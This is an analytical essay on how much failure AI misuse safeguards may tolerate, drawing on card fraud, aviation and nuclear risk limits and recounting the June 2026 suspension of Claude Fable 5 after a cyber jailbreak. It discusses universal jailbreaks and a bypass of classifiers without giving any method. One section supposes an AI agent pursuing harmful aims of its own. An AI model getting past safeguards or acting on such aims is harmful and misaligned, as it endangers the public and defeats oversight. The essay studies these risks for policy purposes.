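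## Catastrophic harm: where the reasoning about payments fails

The hypothetical attack in those calculations killed 500 people. The same formulas would apply to an attack that killed a million, but a developer could no longer learn from experience the way a bank does. A card issuer can set a fraud limit, watch its losses for a year and adjust. This works because its losses are bounded and it can repay them, frauds are numerous, small and mostly independent, victims report them, and thieves want money and fear prison. Similar conditions hold for some AI misuse, but not for the worst of it.

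### Losses that nobody can refund

A credit card's limit caps how much a thief can take, and the issuer can pay the cardholder back. There is no such cap on the harm an engineered disease could do, and nobody can reverse the deaths it causes.

Economists can reasonably reply that governments put a money value on lives whenever they decide how much to spend on crash barriers or clean air, so the rule of spending until the next dollar saves less than a dollar can include deaths. Much AI misuse also causes losses that courts and insurers could handle. If a scam email written by a model costs somebody $5,000, another party can repay the money.

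A regulator can put a price on catastrophic harm, but liability for that amount would give a developer too little financial reason to prevent it. Suppose a regulator values a life at $10 million, so that a disaster killing a million people costs $10 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay 1 per cent of that before going bankrupt. Even if the law made it liable for everything, it would have a financial reason to consider only that 1 per cent when deciding how much to spend on safeguards. An insurer with limited reserves would have the same problem. Liability could therefore work for scams roughly as it does for card fraud, but for the worst cases a regulator would have to set a limit in advance.

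### One jailbreak for ten thousand attackers

Card issuers can predict next year's fraud fairly well because thieves mostly succeed or fail independently of one another. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of getting past an AI safeguard this year. If their outcomes are also independent, about 100 will succeed, and the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

Suppose instead that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that works for all 10,000 attackers, and that nobody succeeds otherwise. The average is still 100 successful attacks a year, but about 99 years in 100 have none and the other has 10,000. A developer would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successful attacks over ten years, and could easily conclude that its safeguard was perfect. The bad year might also do more than 10,000 times the damage of a single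 attack, because it would overwhelm hospitals or security teams that could cope with 100.

A linked failure has the advantage that a single patch can stop everyone exploiting it, whereas a card network whose security design failed might have to replace millions of cards. But the patch can't stop people who already have their answers.

Developers can also try to build safeguards that fail independently, but even a small overlap matters. If a model and a classifier each miss one harmful request in 100 and their failures are independent, one request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the classifier misses a tenth of the requests that the model misses, one in 1,000 gets past both.

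*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Designers must assume that any single failure will happen, however unlikely it is, and make sure it isn't catastrophic. By this standard, a model and a classifier that the same prompt might fool would count as one safeguard until the developer showed that they fail independently.

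### Learning before the first disaster

The Bank of Canada could tighten its limit on counterfeiting because it counted the fakes each year. Nobody can adjust a safeguard against engineered pandemics this way, since the first pandemic might kill millions.

Safety engineers would reply that a regulator can learn from near misses. Airlines report incidents that hurt nobody, and regulators order repairs or, in extreme cases, ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite a statistical model in which repairing faults as they appear makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. They don't think recovering from failures is a suitable strategy when a failure would be irreversible, but they suggest using the same techniques to detect early warnings. A universal jailbreak that a tester finds before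 an attacker does would be one such warning.

Near misses show where a safeguard is weak. To use them to estimate the risk of disaster, a developer also has to know how often a near miss becomes one. If there are 50 serious near misses a year, a disaster happens on average every 200 years if one in 10,000 becomes a disaster, and every two years if one in 100 does.

Records of AI incidents are also poor. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the existing databases are voluntary and hard to combine. Airlines must report engine failures, whereas AI developers can often decide what to disclose.

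### Attackers who do not need a profit

In Quercioli and Smith's break-even equation, counterfeiters give up when their takings no longer cover the cost of production and the expected punishment. The equation needs another term, B, for the value an attacker places on the damage itself. B is zero for an ordinary thief, but a government that wants to ruin an enemy's currency may value the damage at billions of dollars and would be willing to spend $2 on each fake $1 note.

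Punishment is also less of a deterrent to catastrophic attacks. Police cannot arrest a foreign government, though it may fear retaliation if someone traces the attack to it. A person who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear prison.

Higher costs still reduce the number of attempts these attackers can afford. A criminal might expect to make $8,000 from each attempt, whereas an ideological group might have $100,000 and be willing to spend all of it.

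| Cost of one attempt | The criminal | The ideological group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | Keeps going | Makes 20 attempts |
| $10,000 | Stops | Makes 10 attempts |
| $50,000 | Stops | Makes 2 attempts |

A moderate increase in cost can stop a scammer altogether, but it reduces a terrorist group's attempts only in proportion. A developer that measured its success by the fall in scams would therefore overestimate its protection against terrorism.

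Safeguards probably prevent more harm by stopping small ideological groups than by stopping states. A capable state can train its own model or steal one, so a company's safeguards may hardly slow it down. A small group may be just as hard to deter, but it is short of money and expertise.

### When the adversary is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. People disagree about how likely such an agent is to pursue harmful aims of its own, but it is easy to see which parts of the payment argument would no longer apply if one did.

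Becker's account of deterrence would fail first, because a court cannot fine or imprison an AI agent. Its developer can switch it off, but this deters the agent only if its aims give it a reason to avoid being switched off. The cost of an attack also matters little to an agent when the developer pays for the computing. Copies of one agent share the same flaws, so a harmful tendency in one copy is probably present in thousands.

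Test results would also be less informative. The 3/n bound holds only if future behaviour resembles behaviour in the tests, and nobody can assume it will when the system being tested is the adversary.

The credit limit is more useful here. A bank can cap its losses from a customer without knowing whether the customer is honest. Similarly, a developer can limit the money, data and equipment an agent can reach. An agent that can spend $500 and edit one company's draft invoices can do only limited direct damage, whatever its aims. These limits also make the agent less useful, and competitors who grant wider access will tempt the developer to loosen them.

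### Catastrophes in currency and cards

Payments have had disasters of their own, which the usual averages hide.

In 1924 Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese clerk, began forging contracts in the name of the Bank of Portugal. He used these to persuade Waterlow and Sons, a British security printer, to produce banknotes for him from the bank's own plates. Reis had noticed that the bank had no department for catching duplicate serial numbers. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) reports that he spent 200,000 notes of 500 escudos, worth about £1 million or 0.88 per cent of Portugal's GDP.

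No watermark or alert cashier could have stopped the Portuguese banknote fraud of 1925, because the notes were printed from the real plates. A single deception got past every check on the notes, much as a universal jailbreak gets past an AI system's safeguards. The British Historical Society of Portugal's *Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925* (1997) puts the illicit notes at about 16.5 per cent of those in circulation. That is 165,000 per million, or 5,500 times Canada's current limit for counterfeits.

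A Lisbon newspaper exposed the fraud in December 1925. The following May, the army overthrew Portugal's democratic republic, and the country remained a dictatorship until 1974. Historians disagree about how much the fraud contributed. One popular history holds that it brought on the dictatorship, while another historian thinks it "rocked but did not topple" the government of the day. Wigan argues that the main damage was political, because people permanently lost confidence in the republic. The republic was already unstable, with 45 ministries and 25 uprisings in 16 years. But if the fraud contributed even slightly to nearly half a century of dictatorship, that harm far outweighs the £1 million.

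Some counterfeiters want more than profit. In the Second World War, Nazi Germany had prisoners forge British banknotes to damage the Allied economies. According to the Bank of England's *Operation Bernhard*, the forgers could not work out the numbering system, so they had to reuse serial numbers from genuine notes. A clerk at the bank detected a forgery in 1943 when a ledger showed that the bank had already paid out on a note with the same number. But Tiley's *The Third Reich's Bank of England* dates the first discovery earlier, to September 1942, when a bundle of forged £10 notes arrived from a bank in West Africa.

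The face value of the forgeries that people accepted was a poor measure of the harm. Planet Banknote, a website for collectors, puts the forgeries' total face value at £134.6 million and says that only a fraction was ever spent. Yet Britain's security service, MI5, wrote in 1945 that nobody in neutral Europe would accept a Bank of England note "except at a very large discount", according to The National Archives. The Bank of England withdrew every note above £5 and did not issue another £10 note until 1964.

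The card industry has worried about a similar loss of confidence. Cheney and colleagues asked whether a huge data breach, or several in quick succession, could make many people abandon a card system. Customers and shops each use a card because the other does. This normally makes a network resilient, but if enough customers left, shops would have less reason to accept the card, which would drive away more customers.

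Cheney and colleagues also warn against relying on one security design everywhere, because criminals who broke it could exploit the whole payment system almost immediately. Criminals had already moved quickly after a breach at the payment processor RBS WorldPay in 2008, withdrawing $9 million in a single day from cash machines in several dozen cities.

Cheney and colleagues still think it very unlikely that customers would abandon cards en masse, and past breaches had not driven many away. Some industry insiders they interviewed thought this was because customers rarely have to pay for fraud. Refunds may therefore prevent a panic as well as compensate the victim. An AI developer has no similar way to reassure the public after a catastrophe.

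### Dividing the limit by the damage

For a disaster that has never happened, a regulator can begin with the amount of harm it would accept on average. If the limit is L deaths a year and the disaster would kill D people, its probability in any year must be no higher than:

L / D

Suppose the limit is one expected death a year. This would be extremely strict for most activities, given that about 40,000 people die on American roads every year. The last column applies the 3/n rule, treating each year as one test.

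| Deaths in the disaster | Highest acceptable chance per year | Disaster-free years needed to show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A developer can assess each step towards a disaster separately. Someone has to attempt an attack, get past the safeguards, and then succeed in the laboratory and outside it. Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and one in 10,000 of those who get the model's help goes on to kill a million people. The safeguards can then let through one attacker in 2,000 without exceeding the limit. To show that the safeguards are this reliable, the developer would need about 6,000 independent simulated attackers, none of whom got through. That would be very expensive, but much easier than observing the whole process for 3 million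 years.

The result now depends on the figure of one in 10,000, which nobody can test. If the true figure is one in 100, the same safeguards allow 100 expected deaths a year instead of one. The test with 6,000 simulated attackers is also weak evidence that the safeguards work if the next attacker finds a universal jailbreak and shares it.

Treating all expected deaths as equal is also a choice. L/D makes a one-in-a-million annual chance of a million deaths as bad as one certain death every year. Many people would consider the first much worse, because a disaster on that scale could also destroy the institutions that help survivors recover. The EU's fraud ceilings for online payments reflect a similar preference, since they are strictest for the largest payments.

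### How airliners reach one in a billion

Aviation regulators set limits on failure rates far below what testing can show. The FAA allows an airliner system to have a failure that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, about once in a billion flight hours. A failure that might kill or seriously injure a few people can be up to 100 times as common. For an AI service that runs all year, a limit of one in a million per year is almost nine times stricter per hour than the airliner limit for failures that cause multiple deaths.

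Bloomfield and Rushby explain why manufacturers can't prove such a figure by flying test aircraft. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving another n hours. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Manufacturers avoid this by examining a system's design and how it was built until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. If they are 95 per cent confident that there are none, n hours of testing without failure can justify expecting about 10n more hours without failure. They can then build up the evidence in stages. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin with, and the first year's experience would help to justify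 the second.

AI developers can't yet do the first step. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand AI systems well enough, because their inner workings come from training rather than from an engineer's design. They recommend surrounding an AI system with simpler ones that engineers can check. This works well when a simple system can detect the danger, as a speed limiter can. It is much harder in biology, because telling a dangerous question from a harmless one usually takes another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate of one in a trillion, although they describe all such figures as speculative.

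Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure also leaves out deliberate attacks. Manufacturers must consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA excludes sabotage. The figure is therefore no precedent for claiming that an intelligent attacker will succeed only once in a billion attempts.

### When the largest disaster dominates the total

L/D allows for only one size of disaster. Disasters range from small to enormous, and the total harm depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Suppose an event that kills 10 people has a one in 10 chance of happening each year. We can then compare three assumptions about the yearly chance of events that kill 100 people, 1,000 people and so on.

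| Each tenfold larger event is rarer by a factor of | Expected deaths a year if the worst event kills 1 million | Expected deaths a year if it kills 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 63 | 511 |

With a factor of 100, small events cause nearly all the harm, as they do in card fraud, but with a factor of 5, the largest event causes about half of it, whatever its size.

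Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the chance of exceeding a loss x falls only as a power of x:

P(loss > x) ∝ x^(−α)

A smaller α means a fatter tail. The table uses α values of 2, 1 and 0.7. When α is 1 or less and nothing limits the size of the loss, the expected loss is infinite.

Past losses are a poor guide to expected losses in the fat-tailed case. If events become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, and the worst event kills 1 million people, 50 years would typically include about five events that killed 10 people and one that killed 100. Recorded deaths would average three a year, while the true expectation is 63. There is a 78 per cent chance that no larger event would happen in those 50 years.

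The economist Martin Weitzman made a famous argument about such tails in a 2009 paper on climate change. He asked how much society should give up today to guarantee itself a little extra consumption in a future that might turn out catastrophically badly. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If C is future consumption and η measures people's aversion to risk, the expected value of the extra dollar is proportional to:

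E[C^(−η)]

As C approaches zero, the value of a dollar grows without limit. Weitzman then pointed out that people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty fattens the tail. The chance of near-total ruin then shrinks more slowly than the value of a dollar in ruin grows, so the average value of a dollar is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger. Weitzman did not take the result literally, but concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe depends heavily on assumptions about the very worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

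William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the infinite result requires both a fat tail and the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad. People don't behave as though it were, since they accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would also require almost unlimited spending on protection against asteroids and every other remote danger. Robert Pindyck showed that if there is a limit to how bad ruin can be, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. He added that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't spend nearly all its income on each.

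These criticisms remove the infinity, but Weitzman's practical warning still applies. Deaths among people alive today can't exceed about 8 billion, so the expected number of deaths is finite. But in the last row of the table, that number still rises eightfold when the worst case changes from a million deaths to a billion. Regulators can't work out which worst case is right from data about scams or small break-ins, however much they collect.

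Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that cost-benefit analysis is badly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. Planners for climate and natural disasters sometimes test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that works acceptably in most. An AI regulator could test safeguards against the three rows of the table in the same way. It might prefer an expensive identity check that keeps harm low in every row to a cheap filter that is adequate only in the first.

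### Numerical limits in hazardous industries

British regulators combine a numerical limit with a duty to keep reducing risk. In the nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

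The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first published its reasoning in 1988 because it believed the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach from nuclear power to other industries. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

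The "reasonably practicable" standard is stricter than the rule for card fraud. HSE quotes a legal test that weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The operator can stop adding precautions only when the burden of doing so is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

The card issuer stopped spending at $4 million because the next million would have saved only about $625,000, making the cost 1.6 times the savings. If a regulator considered costs grossly disproportionate only when they exceeded ten times the savings, the issuer would have to spend $7 million in total, and its remaining fraud would fall from $1.25 million to about $156,000.

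Inspectors also have to consider how many people a single accident could hurt. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells them to consider both the individual at greatest risk and the risk to society as a whole. British regulators have treated an accident with 50 or more casualties as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For 50 casualties, that limit is an average of 0.01 casualties a year, and at the same average an accident with a million casualties would have to be rarer than once in 100 million years.

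HSE adds that if a safety measure moves a risk onto other people, the added risk to them counts against the measure. Likewise, an AI developer whose safeguards send attackers to a weaker rival model would have to count some of the harm those attackers then do against the safeguards.

ALARP is useful for AI because a regulator can apply it without knowing the exact risk. If a safeguard is cheap and several competitors already use it, a developer will struggle to argue that it is impracticable. FAR.AI's minimum standard is based on similar reasoning. But ALARP applies only below the upper limit of tolerable risk. An operator can't justify an intolerable risk by showing that it has done everything it can afford, and for catastrophic AI misuse, nobody can yet verify whether a model's risk is above or below the limit.

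The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been more reluctant to make its numbers binding. In 1998, an advisory committee proposed making the frequency of reactor core damage a fundamental safety goal, set at one in 10,000 a year (NRC, 2000). The commission later decided not to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right, and insisted that its safety goals are "goals", not limits. In an earlier policy document, the NRC explained that estimates of reactor risk were still too uncertain to use as licensing requirements.

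Nuclear engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about AI misuse. They can also compare their estimates with experience. With roughly 400 reactors worldwide, a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor per year would mean core damage about once every 25 years, so engineers would eventually notice if an estimate were badly wrong. If the NRC would not license reactors based on such estimates, an AI regulator should be at least as wary of approving a model based on a calculated risk of one in a million.

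### Who may loosen a limit

Choosing L means judging how many deaths are acceptable, and calculation cannot replace that judgement. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West warn that AI companies and AI safety organisations are taking this judgement away from the public. The paper comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and is mainly about military uses of AI.

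Khlaaf and Myers West contrast today's developers with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, roughly the level of risk people accept in ordinary life. But he thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk and elected institutions should decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and use a supposed arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify looser limits than older industries have to meet.

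They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In other industries, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit that somebody has already set. Clymer and colleagues' example fits this definition because it takes T as given, but a case in which the developer chose its own T would not.

AI safeguards can fall far short of the standards used in older industries. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a scale that engineers use to rate protective equipment by how often it fails when needed. The lowest level, SIL 1, allows failures between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, and the highest, SIL 4, between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. OpenAI's biology classifiers, which miss about 5 per cent of cases, would reach only SIL 1, and its cyber classifiers, which miss about 19 per cent, would not qualify for any level. Those rates come from deliberately difficult tests, but attackers also look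 for difficult cases.

Their warning about who decides is persuasive, and it applies equally to a company that wants a looser limit and to one that wants a stricter limit for its competitors. Their preferred remedy, traditional safety engineering, fits misuse less well because it begins with a specific system in a specific setting, while a general-purpose model has millions of users with different aims. They consider attack testing by AI developers ill-defined and insufficient, which is fair if a developer offers it as proof of safety. But attempts to break the safeguards still provide some of the best evidence available of how well they resist deliberate misuse.

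### Separating the two kinds of misuse

A developer can use the reasoning about payments for misuse that meets most of its conditions. The table applies them to some common examples.

| Misuse | Is the worst case limited? | Would losses show up in time to adjust? | Do cost and punishment deter the attacker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam emails | Yes, for each victim | Mostly, if victims report them | Usually |
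| Break-in at one company | Usually | Often | Usually, unless a state is responsible |
| Self-spreading attack on widely used software | No | Perhaps not | Criminals, but not always states |
| Engineered disease | No | No | Often not |
| AI agent with harmful aims | Only by what it can reach | Perhaps not | Punishment does not |

For scams, a developer can estimate the losses, compare them with the harm of blocking honest users, and accept some misuse. It may sometimes choose badly, but it can correct the mistake the following year. For an engineered disease, the first serious mistake could leave no chance to learn from it, so an average loss rate is the wrong basis for a limit. The developer needs a ceiling on risk set by somebody else, safeguards that don't all fail together, and a way to restrict the capability when it can't show that the risk is below the ceiling.

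Cyberattacks are the hardest to classify. A criminal who encrypts one company's files and demands a ransom behaves much like a card thief, but similar code could spread through software that thousands of hospitals and power companies use. A developer may be unable to tell from the request which the attacker intends, or whether the attacker can control the code after releasing it. It would be safer to classify such requests by the worst damage the answer could plausibly do than by the damage most attackers intend.

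The classification also has to change as models improve, because a miss rate that is harmless with a weaker model could become intolerable once a model can guide a novice through the difficult laboratory steps.

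## What developers and governments have accepted so far

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy for managing the most serious risks from their models. In a typical framework, the developer names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. These capability thresholds determine when a developer should add safeguards, but not how often the safeguards may fail. A bank would be in a similar position if it checked payments more carefully on cards with limits above $10,000 but never decided how much fraud to accept on those cards.

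### Severity without probability

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. None stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, though some described severity. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

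If a company's framework mentions only how many people an attack would kill, readers can tell little about how much harm the company would accept. An attack that kills 100 people causes 10 expected deaths a year if it has a one in 10 chance of happening each year, but only one expected death every 10,000 years if the chance is one in a million.

Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks also set no measurable limits for the safeguards themselves, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. No company documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost none had sought outside advice on it.

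Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a research group that helped write one of the 12 frameworks, and many of their scores are matters of judgement. They read only published documents, so companies may have stricter limits that they keep private. But anyone can check whether a published framework contains a number, and regulators can't use a limit they haven't been shown.

Some frameworks have become less precise. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates.

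Capability is also only one part of risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out external factors, such as who is trying to cause it. Two equally capable models would cross the same threshold even if anyone with an email address could use one and only a dozen verified laboratories could use the other.

### Measuring risk against a moving baseline

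Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at a chosen baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have used baselines including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a new model appears to add. Suppose that a certain kind of attack would kill an average of 10 people a year without AI, 20 with the developer's previous model, 28 with a rival's model, and 30 with the developer's new model.

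| Baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 20 deaths a year |
| The developer's previous model | 10 deaths a year |
| The rival's model | 2 deaths a year |

A reasonable argument for the last row is that if the rival's model is already on sale, keeping the new one off the market would save only two lives a year. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

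If every company reasons this way, small increases in risk can compound. Suppose each new model may add up to 5 per cent to the risk from existing models. After 20 releases, the total could be 2.7 times its starting level, even though every release met the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, because absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

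Under several frameworks, a developer's obligations can depend on what its competitors have released. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a provision on marginal risk relative to competitors in the third version of its framework. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a second model with the same ability might never reach it.

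Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards when the benchmark is the best protection available. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, and FAR.AI's minimum standard similarly asks developers to match defences that others already use. A developer that instead compares its model with the riskiest one on the market can justify weaker protection.

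### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them, and justify releasing a model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, halt the release or withdraw the model.

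The Code also requires a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit, to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. (Anthropic also uses "safety margin" for the harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block.) If a developer's limit were a one in 1,000 chance of some disaster each year, and its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, it would need an estimate below one in 10,000.

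The developer chooses the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that the Code accepts risk estimates in numbers, such as a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate". They also find that companies often leave out the safety margin.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

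This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promised a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent could be fined if a test found 2 per cent, but it would be much harder to show that a developer promising "appropriate" safeguards had broken its promise. Visa and the European Commission avoided this problem in their card fraud rules by setting the percentages themselves. The maximum fine is also small, at about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026.

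### How Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026 the US government acted on a safeguard failure, although it had not published any limit on such failures. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day it had released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners that used it to defend software.

Accounts conflict over what the government thought of the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its launch. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

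Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the crisis to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

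The government acted the next day. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they did not explain (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that ordered it to obtain a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

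The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

Governments normally use export controls to restrict sales of goods such as weapons and advanced chips. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to AI models unprecedented. Export control specialists questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this, because Anthropic doesn't ship these models to customers, who use them remotely. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

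Amazon had reported a technique, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's reasons

The government never published the order or the evidence behind it, and two news agencies that saw Lutnick's letter describe it differently. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he cited laws about that kind of risk but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

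Officials were more specific with Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, and they accused Anthropic of brushing off their concerns. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused.

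The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If there were other reasons, the order is weaker evidence of how much jailbreaking the government would tolerate.

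### Anthropic's case against the recall

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that some jailbreaks would get past the safeguards. It later argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that if the government applied that standard to everyone, developers would essentially have to stop releasing leading models.

The company also disputed the danger. It said that the bypass reached only into the classifiers' safety margin, and that weaker models anyone could use found the same software flaws.

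Anthropic ran the tests behind this claim itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with officials' statement that the workaround gave access to everything the model could do. But the controls ended only after Anthropic had built a repair, which is consistent with the government's complaint that it should have offered one sooner.

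The better argument is that this particular failure did little harm. The argument about halting the whole industry is weaker, because a standard that no current product can meet may still be right if the products are dangerous enough. Regulators have grounded entire fleets of aircraft on that basis.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

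### How much failure each side would tolerate

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Taken literally, this requires a failure rate of zero, which no test could confirm.

It may be impossible to block every jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets through, or whether the answer would be dangerous.

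Even a slightly looser reading, in which the government would recall a model after its first narrow jailbreak, is extremely demanding. If people made 12 million serious attempts on a model each year, a 95 per cent chance of a year without a narrow jailbreak would require that each attempt have no more than about a four-in-a-billion chance of success. Fable 5's public bug bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, a rate nearly 5,000 times higher. At that rate, 12 million attempts would produce about 240.

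The government's decision to lift the controls implies much more tolerance, because it accepted a repair that might still let through up to 1 per cent of attempts to use the reported technique. If those attempts were independent, somebody who tried 100 times could have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, a 1 per cent miss rate is acceptable for this technique because the misses are nearly harmless, but the same rate could be far too high for a more dangerous one.

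Another way to work out what officials must have believed is to compare the cost of the suspension with the damage they feared. Suppose that 19 days without Fable 5 cost Anthropic and its users $1 billion, and that the feared attack would have done $100 billion of damage. The suspension was then worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of that attack by more than one percentage point. If attackers could do the same things with other models, as Anthropic maintains, the suspension barely reduced the chance.

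Anthropic's position doesn't imply a single tolerable rate either. The company expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and suspects that someone will eventually find a universal one. It is willing to keep a model on sale despite any number of minor jailbreaks. It said its safeguards brought Fable 5's risk to a level "comparable to the risks of existing models", which is a marginal-risk test with competitors as the baseline. It did not say what would make it withdraw a model voluntarily.

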